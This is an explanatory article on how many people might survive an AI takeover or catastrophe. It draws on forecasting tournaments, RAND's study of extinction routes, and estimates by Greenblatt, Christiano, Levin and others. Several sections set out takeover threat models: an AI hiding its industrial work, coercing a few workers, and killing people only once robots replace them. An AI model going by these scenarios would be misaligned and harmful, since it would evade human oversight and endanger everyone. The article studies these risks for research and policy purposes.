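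Many participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest forecasting exercise on the subject, found the argument that so many people would be hard to kill persuasive. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament in 2022, and 169 people estimated the chances of different disasters and tried to persuade one another. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about short-term events, and 89 were experts on various risks. The tournament counted a fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction.

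The last column of this table shows each group's median estimate for extinction divided by its median for a catastrophe. This gives only a rough idea of how often the forecasters expected a catastrophe to end in extinction.

| Cause and forecasters | Kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
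| AI, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear war, according to superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only about a fifth as likely to cause extinction. So even the more sceptical group expected an AI catastrophe to be much harder to survive than a nuclear one.

They doubted extinction mainly for practical reasons. One team called killing all but 5,000 people "incredibly difficult", since an AI would have to use enormous resources to track people down. Another noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that perhaps ten thousand belong to uncontacted peoples, who need nothing from the rest of the world. A third argued that an AI at war with humanity would have no more reason to exterminate villagers in Papua New Guinea than to exterminate raccoons, because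 neither could threaten it.

The numbers themselves deserve less weight now. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a check of the 38 questions with known answers, both groups turned out to have underestimated AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did. Superforecasters had also put the chance of "transformative" AI by 2070, meaning AI that made the world economy grow by at least 15% in a year, at only 3.75%, according to AISafety.info's *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*

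Doubts about AI progress explain only part of the superforecasters' optimism about human survival. After the tournament, the organizers asked people to suppose that artificial general intelligence, AI that can cheaply replace all human labour, arrived by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median estimate for 2200 was 3%.

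Forecasters' accuracy on the questions with known answers had almost no correlation with their views about long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few people changed their minds, even though the tournament offered money for persuading others. The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which pays a lot of attention to existential risk. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages.

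The institute's follow-up study brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Because these estimates differ so much, the arguments behind them are more useful than the numbers.

### People an AI might not bother to kill

The comparison with raccoons applies to an adversary that attacks only its rivals. AISafety.info, a team of specialists and volunteers who answer questions about AI risk, responds to the comparison in *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* They accept that an AI might ignore remote people who weren't rebuilding civilization. But a misaligned AI in full control of the world could keep expanding its industry until it ran short of matter and energy in the solar system. It might cover the land with power stations and data centres, killing the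 people living there as a side effect.

By a rough calculation, waste heat alone could become a problem within a decade if machine industry doubled its energy use every year. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Starting from 20 terawatts, machine industry would use about 20,000 terawatts after ten years. Unless that energy came from sunlight the Earth already absorbs, it would heat the planet by more than 10°C. Doubling every year is only an assumption, and the world's energy use has never grown nearly that fast. If it doubled every 30 years, the same growth would take three centuries.

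Living in the Sahara or on a distant island would not protect people from this, because the whole planet would get hotter. One of the tournament's teams similarly argued that an AI might cool the planet without regard for people, because computers run better at lower temperatures than people need.

There are reasons to doubt it would come to this. Another team asked why an AI would confine itself to the Earth when space has so much more material. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) develops that idea, arguing that a machine civilization wouldn't need air, water or mild weather, and could limit human interference by building industry elsewhere instead of conquering the Earth. But according to the paper, this would probably take decades or a century and depend on the Earth's economy for most of that time. An AI might therefore build a great deal on Earth first.

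Protecting people might also require very little of an AI. A contributor to the online discussion *But why would the AI kill us?* guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow an AI's growth by closer to a month than a year. The AI would probably accept even a small delay only if it wanted to spare people.

AISafety.info lists several other ways the outcome could be avoided: nobody builds such an AI, its developers succeed in giving it good aims, or people stop it partway through a takeover. The argument from side effects is therefore strong only if none of these happens, but in that case living somewhere remote would offer little protection.

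### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Vermeer and his RAND colleagues Lathrop and Moon looked for specific ways an AI could cause human extinction. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try.

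They examined three scenarios and reached a different verdict on each.

- **Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- **Engineered pathogens.** The team couldn't tell whether this was a likely route to extinction, but couldn't rule it out. Some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to act again to reach them.
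- **Deliberate extreme warming.** The team concluded that warming could make the whole planet uninhabitable if it went far beyond ordinary climate change. The AI would have to carry out a huge industrial project and hide it from everyone who might stop it. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report calls this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of the hypothesis, but says it is unclear what part AI would play.

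Combining these methods could make extinction more likely. Whatever the method, the team found that an AI would need four things to succeed:

1. the aim of causing extinction;
2. control of the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer thinks the attempt would fail if any of these were missing, but he considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. He opposes stopping AI development because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger.

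The first requirement, that the AI aims to cause extinction, is the most open to question. In RAND's three scenarios, extinction would take so much deliberate work that nobody could cause it by accident. But none of the three covers an AI that is indifferent to humans and keeps expanding its industry, which could cause extinction without aiming to.

### The critics' reply

Some existential risk researchers objected that RAND had used the wrong threshold, because an AI could take control of the world without killing everyone, or even most people. For example, the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 soon after Germany bombed Rotterdam, killing about 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or roughly 0.01%. Once an AI was in control, it could kill the rest by any method and at any speed. The difficulties RAND identified in reaching isolated communities would then matter much less, because the AI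 would have unlimited time.

The critics also doubted that three researchers could predict the plans of an AI far more intelligent than themselves, and saw no reason for it to use only the three methods the researchers had studied.

In the discussion that followed, one reader thought the critics had changed the subject, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of extinction, and taking over the world wouldn't make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. The reader also wanted the critics to describe a strategy that would work before they dismissed RAND's doubts about the ones it had examined. The critics answered that whoever controls a population can do much more than fire weapons at it, including ordering some people to kill others.

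The reader was right about what RAND tested. But the main obstacle to extinction in RAND's pathogen scenario is that some people would survive the first attack, and that is much less of an obstacle to an AI that can keep attacking for centuries. The critics' argument also assumes that the takeover lasts and that the AI either wants everyone dead or doesn't care whether they live. A quick surrender doesn't imply either assumption.

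Germany needed Dutch farms, railways and workers, and most of the Dutch population was still alive when Allied armies freed the country after five years of occupation. After a worldwide AI takeover, there would be no outside armies to free people. But an AI might also need workers, and that need could protect people for a while.

### Could an AI manage without people?

Of RAND's requirements, today's AI most clearly fails to meet the fourth. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, has proposed a way to tell when that changes. Cotra calls an AI population "self-sufficient" if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. It would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build the robots to do this work. An AI that killed everyone before it could do these things would destroy itself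 too.

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI running. Many of them work outside technology companies, digging ore, driving trucks or climbing poles to replace cables.

AI Impacts, a research group, points out that many of the skills needed to make chips and maintain power grids exist only in the minds of engineers, who pass them on through experience. An AI might work these skills out, but it couldn't be sure it had them right without testing its whole supply chain. If it killed everyone first, it would risk its future on skills it had never used.

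The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks unwritten know-how could be a large obstacle to AI doing without humans. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, his debate with Cotra, he says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this kind of knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that a more capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

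**Robots.** Five million robots now work in factories (Euronews, *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested*, 2026), but most repeat a narrow task and rely on people to supply and repair them. Humanoid robots could in principle do a wider range of jobs. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *What is a humanoid robot?* (2026) cites an estimate that manufacturers shipped 16,500 of them in the third quarter of 2026, up 347% on a year earlier.

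Most humanoid robots do little useful work so far. Sellers (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that most are still in laboratories and showrooms. According to Blake (2026) in *Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026*, their hands often fail to grasp things, and they run for two to four hours on a charge, while industrial shifts last 8 to 12 hours. An industrial model costs between $30,000 and $150,000 to make.

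The shortage of humanoid robots might not last long. Shipments of 16,500 a quarter come to 66,000 a year. If that figure doubled every year, factories would have made more than 20 million humanoids after eight years, or after four if it quadrupled every year. But it would take several of today's robots to replace one worker, even at simple tasks, and many would break down before the later ones were built.

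Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about what happens to those limits. In January 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. She thinks robots are limited more by their control software than by their bodies, and software is improving quickly. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* summarizes an interview in which she expected AI to surpass the best human experts at all remote computer work in the early 2030s, and to be able to run factories, repairs and mining without people only a year or two later.

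Lee gives less than a 10% chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years. His median guess is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10–20% chance it never happens. He has watched delivery robots and self-driving cars work well in trials and then spread slowly because they cost too much to build and repair. He also expects most companies to automate 95–99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest. A mine in Chile, for example, might need only a few workers, but they would have to be on site.

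Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The 2026 shipments are evidence that he was, although we can learn little from robots in showrooms about cost and repair, which worry him more. His estimate of 50 years now looks too long, but current robots are still a long way from running a chip factory on their own.

An AI wouldn't need a complete industry on the first day. Like human survivors of a collapse, it could get by for a while on what the dead left behind. In one online argument about this, a participant expected the power stations to fail within weeks or months. Another imagined a human-level AI that ran on a single chip, had a solar panel and controlled two robots. It could search the ruins for more chips and panels and add another copy of itself for every set it found.

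Such an AI would be hard to deprive of power quickly, because solar panels can last for decades and need no fuel. But it would be much weaker than an AI that controlled the world's data centres, and it would have to learn to make chips before the old ones wore out. With only two robots, it could not hunt down survivors on other continents.

An AI's dependence on people could stop protecting most of humanity before the AI is fully self-sufficient, because it might need only a small share of them. Cotra and Lee discuss a stage when an AI has all the expert knowledge and directs unskilled workers, who wear cameras and earpieces. Cotra suggests that millions of robots and a few thousand people might be enough. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions of people, but agrees that this stage could come a decade or more before robots can do everything.

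An AI that needs tens of millions of willing workers depends on people who could refuse to work, and it has to keep farms and cities functioning to support them. If it needs only a thousand, it could get them by threatening people or recruiting those who want to be on the winning side.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar transition. Growth would be fairly gradual at first because people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots, though AI could design the machines and manage the workers. Those robots could then mine, build factories and make more robots.

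The same order of events appears in one scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AI systems take power while people still run the economy, and the survivors of the war that follows live in comfort. The systems then build enough robots to replace human workers. Nobody notices because people no longer have the authority to investigate. The systems start killing people only when the robots are ready. The scenario is fictional, but it shows that an AI could meet RAND's fourth requirement after a takeover instead of before one.

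At present, AI's dependence on human labour is a better reason to expect survivors than the number of people or how widely they are spread. This dependence might not deter an AI that placed no value on its own survival, or a person who used AI to carry out an attack. In those cases, the number and spread of people would again be fairly good reasons to expect survivors, because the machines would stop working without human labour before they could go after everyone who was left.

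### Which preparations would help?

Most preparations for other disasters would also help against an AI, but only until it was securely in control.

| Preparation | If the AI stops or breaks down | While people are still fighting it | Once it securely controls the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored food | Saves lives, as in any famine | Lets people hold out or refuse to work for it | Delays hunger until the stores run out or the AI takes them |
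| Remote refuges | Protect people from disease and violence | Force the AI to act far from its own machines | Delay discovery |
| Spare transformers | Shorten the blackout | Restore power to both sides | Help the AI |
| Skills that don't rely on AI | Keep essential services going | Make it easier to switch AI off | Useful only if the AI leaves people free to use them |

Food stores and refuges could determine whether people survive, as long as AI depends on people. Suppose an AI released a disease that killed nearly everyone, and its power supply and robots then failed within five years. A group of 1,000 people on an isolated island with ten years' worth of grain could outlast it. If the AI could replace its own machines, no stockpile would be large enough, because the people would use up their supplies while the AI increased its own.

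Refuges against an adversary would also need different qualities from refuges against nuclear winter. Australia and New Zealand do well in studies of island refuges because they have large farms, ports and working industry, but an adversary could easily find all of these. Hidden groups would be safer from a search, but they would have less food and fewer people. Publishing a list of the best refuges helps people prepare for a volcanic eruption, but it would also help an adversary.

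Spare transformers help restore the grid after a solar storm, but a restored grid would also power any data centre connected to it. Engineers fighting an AI would need to power a hospital without powering the computers nearby. Shutting down the internet raises the same difficulty, since people and AI both depend on it.

Skills may be harder to preserve than equipment. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine whether natural selection would maintain people's independence from AI. In the model, people who can manage without AI usually have slightly fewer children than those who rely on it, but when AI fails, only the independent people have children. Occasional failures can therefore keep some independent people in the population, but perhaps too few to control AI. The model is a poor forecast because real societies change over years, not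 generations. Its distinction between living without AI and controlling it is still useful, because a village that can feed itself without AI may have nobody who can tell whether an AI is safe.

Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* calls every other kind of resilience "meaningless" if humanity goes extinct. Resilience can't help after extinction, but stored food and isolated communities would make some routes to extinction harder. RAND's team couldn't rule out extinction by disease, but found that isolated communities were the main obstacle to it.

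Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, improving surveillance for new diseases and restricting the means of causing extreme warming. These measures would help whether the danger came from an AI, a government or an accident. He also recommends AI safety research, even to people who doubt that AI could cause extinction. Stockpiles mostly help survivors hold out longer against a self-sufficient adversary, so preventing a takeover would do far more good than preparing to survive one.

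People could also try to preserve AI's dependence on them. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole system that produces and runs AI, estimate how many people it needs, and track that number as it falls. Governments could require that people keep some of the essential jobs in power stations and chip factories. This would be expensive, and companies, which Cotra expects to race to automate, would have strong reasons to resist it. It would work only if the people in those jobs could recognize a dangerous AI and were willing to stop working for it.

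## How many people would survive an AI takeover?

Estimates of the share of humanity that would die after an AI takeover range from about half to everyone. They assume that misaligned AI systems have already taken control, so they depend on what the systems would then do with people. RAND thought an AI would need four things to cause extinction, and an AI securely in control might have all of them except the aim of causing it.

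In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research made one of the most detailed estimates. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he guesses that a takeover would kill about half of the people then alive, on average across the possible outcomes, and would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

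Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI were to rewrite people's brains to make them approve of the AI, or scan their brains and run them as software ("uploading"), unless they consent or would accept the result on reflection. He defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years because of the takeover. He expects most deaths to come within a few years, though full extinction could take much longer.

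### Three causes of death

An AI might kill people to take over, or to protect its position afterwards. A weaker AI would have more reason to do so, because it would be less sure of succeeding without killing anyone. Failed attempts could also kill many people. If there were many rogue AIs, it would be more likely that one of them would gain from something like a pandemic. But an AI that still needed human allies might do better by killing few people.

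Greenblatt based his guess partly on human coups, which usually kill a small share of a country's people. A critic objected that coup leaders want a population to rule over, while an AI wouldn't. Greenblatt replied that rulers who get their income from minerals don't need many citizens either, and that plotters often avoid bloodshed because doing so makes a coup more likely to succeed.

Greenblatt is less convincing about nuclear war, which another critic thought might be an AI's quickest route to power. He guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, but in the worst war that Xia's team modelled, only 15% to 20% of people survive.

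**Industrial expansion.** An AI in control might keep building factories and power stations until the oceans boiled or nothing could grow. Greenblatt thinks this would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to keep people alive.

A misaligned AI might actively want to kill people, or to change them in ways that amount to death. People feature heavily in AI training data, which might give the AI strange preferences about them in particular. Greenblatt considers this unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the people now alive.

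### Greenblatt's arithmetic

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| An active wish to kill | 4% | 8% chance that many people die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | 25% of people die on average |

The last row applies only if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. Adding the chances of extinction gives

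15% + 4% + 5% = 24%

which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. If the causes are independent, the total is slightly lower, at 1 − (0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95), or about 22%.

He estimates that in the other 75% of cases, an average of 35% of people die. Expected deaths are therefore

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) = 0.51

or about 4.1 billion of today's 8 billion people.

Greenblatt doesn't show how he got the 35%, but his other figures roughly reproduce it. They imply that, in the cases without extinction, expansion kills about 16% of people, the takeover about 21%, and the AI's wish to kill people about 4%. If these causes are independent, the share who die is 1 − (0.84 × 0.79 × 0.96), or about 36%.

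Every input is a guess, because nobody has observed a takeover. Greenblatt's estimate has also changed. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, which began in 2023, he first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people. He then lowered it to about a third, and later to 20%.

The average of one half combines a 25% chance that nobody survives with a 75% chance of outcomes in which, on average, more than 5 billion people survive, so it is not a forecast that half of humanity will die.

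### Why sparing people would be cheap

An AI trying to expand as fast as possible would lose a little time by keeping people alive. It could build up industry until it was able to make shelters, pause while it moved everyone into them, and then continue expanding. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. If the AI then spread through other galaxies over billions of years, he estimates that the delay would reduce the resources it could eventually reach by well under a billionth.

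The ways of sparing people that use the fewest resources are not the most pleasant. Leaving the Earth livable would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, but keeping people in shelters on a ruined planet would take even less, and running them as software might take only about a trillionth. So an AI with a very slight concern for people might save their lives and still destroy almost everything around them.

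The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument in 2023, in the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?* He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources comes to about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment, and would do so to respect gods they don't believe in. An AI could care about humans no more than people care about these things and still be willing to use the resources needed to keep humans alive.

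Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that an AI would have at least this slight motivation. Its training might make it care a little about people, or it might keep them alive in return for something from someone else, such as aliens it might one day meet who valued living humans. He also counts "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict how the other reasons. In later comments he gave trade more weight than kindness, perhaps 60% to 40%. The 85% figure is therefore hard to trust, because much of it depends on the wishes of civilizations that nobody has detected.

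He then allows a 20% chance that slight concern wouldn't be enough. This leaves a 0.85 × 0.80, or about 70%, chance that the AI has slight concern and that it is enough. He also thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AI would care much more, enough to use over a thousandth of its resources on people. That lowers the chance that its concern isn't enough from 20% to about 15%, which raises the overall chance of success to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. The remaining 28% falls to roughly 25% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

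### When slight concern would not be enough

An impatient AI might refuse to wait. If it valued the next few weeks far more than the distant future, a month's delay could seem like a large loss, even if it barely reduced the resources available in a billion years. But impatience would also make a takeover less attractive, since much of the benefit would come later, and would make the AI more willing to accept a deal from humans.

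Competition seems a more serious problem. If several AIs are racing for the same resources and can't agree to slow down, one that paused alone for a week might lose most of its share to the others, even though they would lose almost nothing if they all paused. In 2023, Christiano thought this kind of conflict was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Competition could also reduce AIs' concern for people over time. If AIs keep building new AIs, those that devote no resources to people may grow faster and leave more successors.

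Very capable AIs might avoid this by making agreements they could all check and enforce, but they would need to do so before the race ruined the Earth.

An AI might also care slightly about saving people but never get around to it. Someone might gladly pay a penny to save a rare snail in another country but never do it, because finding out how would take an afternoon. Greenblatt notes that people and organizations are very bad at acting on tiny priorities, even when doing so would take few resources. He thinks an AI that was already managing a vast industrial project might do better.

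A critic of Greenblatt's argument objected that even a tiny share of an AI's resources could be too much for it to give up. A billionth of everything an AI could reach might be a galaxy with a hundred billion stars. If the AI compared saving humanity with everything else it could do with that galaxy, a slight preference for people would not be enough to save them. Greenblatt answered that he meant a willingness to give up a small share of whatever one has, and that few people would kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. The critic thought this kind of concern was common in humans but a poor fit for AIs trained by trial and error. If the critic is right, slight concern would usually fail to save people, and Greenblatt's 20% is far too low.

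### The case that everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are the best-known defenders of the view that a takeover would kill everyone. They wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and helped write *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which states that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction".

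Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* gives several reasons. An AI could use the energy stored in living things, including people. If it surrounded the Sun with machines to collect its light, the Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched it. And people who had built one superintelligence could build another to rival it. One reply was that an AI could guard every human with several robots, using a tiny fraction of its resources.

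Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if an AI cared slightly about people, its other preferences would distort that concern (*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on their book's website). Many people want to preserve nature, but given the power, some would remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might similarly want to change it.

The AI might also care about the wrong thing. It might grant everyone's wishes until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or force people to live by the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. If it decided that all animals counted almost equally, it might build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that are the most numerous animals on Earth. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to show how many ways concern can go wrong, and don't predict any of them.

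This argument gives more reason to doubt that the future would be good than to doubt that people would survive. People who lived under the values of the 2020s forever would have lost a great deal, but they would be alive, as would many others in these examples. The argument supports a prediction of extinction only if most kinds of slight concern lead to death or to changes so large that they amount to death.

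Soares and Greenblatt agree on more than their conclusions suggest, and disagree mainly about how likely an AI is to keep ordinary, living people alive. In reply to Greenblatt's notes, Soares wrote that they agreed a rogue superintelligence would permanently ruin the future and at best keep people as something like zoo animals. Soares had already accepted that an AI might store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but he thinks most people would call that death. Greenblatt would often call it death too, since he doesn't count uploading as survival if people wouldn't accept it.

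A commenter on Greenblatt's notes accepted the structure of his argument but put the chance that the AI would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10% to 15%. The commenter gave about a 1% chance that this concern would come from training, because developers who could instil it reliably would probably have prevented the takeover. They assigned another 1% to acausal trade with humans in other branches of reality, and 5% to 10% to trade with aliens. They thought that even kind aliens might be content with other happy beings in humanity's place.

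Greenblatt thinks some respect for other beings' wishes could appear without much deliberate effort, as it does in humans. Today's AI systems learn from human writing, and most behave fairly kindly. Researchers dispute how much this behavior tells us about far more capable systems, and *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes the question as an important disagreement between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Yudkowsky and Soares give current behavior little weight, because an AI that acts well when it has few options may act very differently once it can reshape the world.

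### Would an AI kill half of humanity?

The AI researcher John Clark Levin thinks outcomes in the middle are unlikely. In 2026 he gave this rough forecast, which covers futures with and without a takeover.

| Outcome | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions | 29% |
| Superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people | 8% |
| Superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people | 63% |

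Levin doubts that an AI takeover would kill billions of people and leave billions alive, mainly because humans would fight back. If an AI's factories began to heat the oceans, people would either defeat the AI while they still could or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die and billions to survive, the AI would have to care enough about people to take power without killing them, but too little to avoid killing billions afterwards.

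He also argues that defences tend to work until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic unless patients overwhelm them, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses. Similarly, most plane accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

Levin also expects some AIs to be irrational. When today's systems defy people, they often seem confused or openly malicious, so he doubts that a rogue AI would calmly calculate how much it would lose by sparing humanity.

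The argument about fighting back is strongest for an AI that has not fully won. Greenblatt is mostly concerned with AIs that already hold effectively all power, and such an AI has little reason to exterminate people who can't threaten it, however angry they are. The comparison with plane crashes is also selective. Disasters with a middling death toll, such as the Black Death, are not rare, although an AI, unlike a plague, could decide to kill the survivors.

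Levin calculates that about 89% of people would die, on average, if a takeover happened. His table gives that result if takeovers make up the first two rows, or 37% of all futures, and the middle row kills half of humanity on average:

(29 + 4) ÷ 37 = 89%

This excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody. If such takeovers made up 10 of the 63 percentage points in the last row, the average would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or 70%. Much of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may therefore depend on how often an AI could take power without a fight.

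### Takeover and death in Christiano's estimates

Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a common method of training AI on human feedback, has long kept the chance of takeover separate from the chance of death. In 2023 he published these estimates:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover at some point | 22% |
| Most people die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
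| Most people die for other reasons, such as war with new weapons | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future | 46% |

Every row except the first covers the ten years after AI makes human labour obsolete. Dividing 11% by 22% gives about an even chance that most people would die if AI took over. The 46% is the sum of 22% for takeover, 9% for other deaths, and 15% for other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dictatorship. Christiano said his numbers had about half a significant figure and could change from one day to the next.

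Christiano's estimates of near-term risk have since risen. When he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that "most people could die" after a permanent loss of control over superintelligence. By November, he thought the risk of a takeover within a year was closer to 10% than to 1%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026).

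*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that, in the same month, Christiano gave "maybe 20 percent" for the chance that misaligned AI would stop his listeners from living normally within a year. This estimate covers not only deaths but also people who are enslaved or suffer from collateral damage.

In the same Toronto lecture, he said that an AI accident was the most likely way for most of the audience to die (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). Cancer causes about a quarter of deaths in Canada, so his claim implies a lifetime risk of dying in an AI accident of roughly 20% or more. None of these figures can be used as an estimate of the chance of extinction.

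### How much does one guess matter?

A simplified version of Greenblatt's estimate shows which guess matters most. His 15% chance of extinction through industrial expansion matches the 15% chance that an AI has no concern for people at all. If p is the chance that it has at least slight concern, and the three causes are independent, then

P(extinction) = 1 − (p × 0.96 × 0.95)

The table changes one input at a time and assumes that 35% of people still die whenever humanity survives.

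| Change | Chance of extinction | Expected share killed |
|---|---|---|
| None (p = 85%) | 22% | 50% |
| Extinction from a wish to kill rises from 4% to 8% | 26% | 52% |
| Slight concern falls from 85% to 50% | 54% | 70% |
| Extinction during the takeover rises from 5% to 50% | 59% | 73% |
| Slight concern falls from 85% to 12.5% | 89% | 93% |

The last row uses the middle of the commenter's range. Someone can therefore accept the rest of Greenblatt's analysis and still expect almost everyone to die. But doubling the risk from an active wish to kill barely changes the result.

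The share of takeovers that would cause extinction, which is a guess, also affects how to interpret public warnings. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. If only a takeover could cause extinction, his estimate would imply a takeover risk of over 40% if a quarter of takeovers did so, but a risk of just over 10% would be enough if nearly all did.

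### Why the dispute should change few decisions

Greenblatt thinks most people should make much the same choices whether a takeover would kill 25% of humanity or 90%. In either case, humans would lose control of their future, and the future would probably be much worse. Christiano similarly called the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%.

Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10% and a safety policy would cut it to 5%. If a takeover kills a quarter of humanity on average, the policy saves 100 million lives in expectation. If it kills 90%, the policy saves 360 million. The policy would be worth almost any reasonable cost in both cases.

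The number of people who would survive matters more for what people tell the public. In the discussion of Soares's article, one participant argued that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so warning them that everyone will almost certainly die would be misleading if their real chance of dying were much lower. Soares replied that his article explained only what an AI with no concern for people would do.

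How many people would survive could also affect which precautions are worth taking in case prevention fails. Greenblatt notes that some measures could reduce deaths from failed takeover attempts even if they didn't stop AI from eventually taking over.

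## What do survivable bad outcomes involving AI look like?

AI could do enormous harm without killing everyone. The outcomes below range from a few weeks without electricity to a dictatorship that might outlast every government in history. The deadliest are not the hardest to reverse. The death tolls are rough guesses, except the one for nuclear war, which comes from the worst war Xia's team modelled.

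| Outcome | Who dies | Who decides afterwards | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-assisted attack disables infrastructure for weeks | Hundreds to tens of thousands, mostly sick and elderly people | The same governments as before | Repairs and outside help |
| People stop a rogue AI at great cost | A few people to millions, depending on what they have to shut down | Human governments, perhaps with emergency powers | Rebuilding, if no copies of the AI remain |
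| AI helps to start a nuclear war | Up to about 5 billion | The surviving states and communities | Recovery, perhaps over centuries |
| AI takes over but spares most people | Almost nobody to just under half of humanity | The AI | Very little, once AI no longer needs human workers |
| People gradually lose influence amid prosperity | Few or none at first | Companies and governments that AI increasingly runs | Laws and elections early on, perhaps nothing later |
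| A small group uses AI to rule permanently | Perhaps only the group's opponents | The group, or AI that enforces its rules | A split in the group, a rival power or a technical failure |

### An attack that disables infrastructure for weeks

Hackers already use AI against organizations that run essential services. On December 5, 2026, the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI to attack governments, police and other critical sectors around the world since at least October (Skinner 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). The same week, the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

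One of these tools, ARTEX, looks for weaknesses in computer systems and helps exploit them. The FBI first warned about it in November. According to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), hackers were misusing ARTEX within weeks of its release in July, and it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on October 8. A search of internet records up to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control pages, about 90% of which first appeared after October 8. Some belonged to security researchers, but the tool kept spreading after its removal from GitHub.

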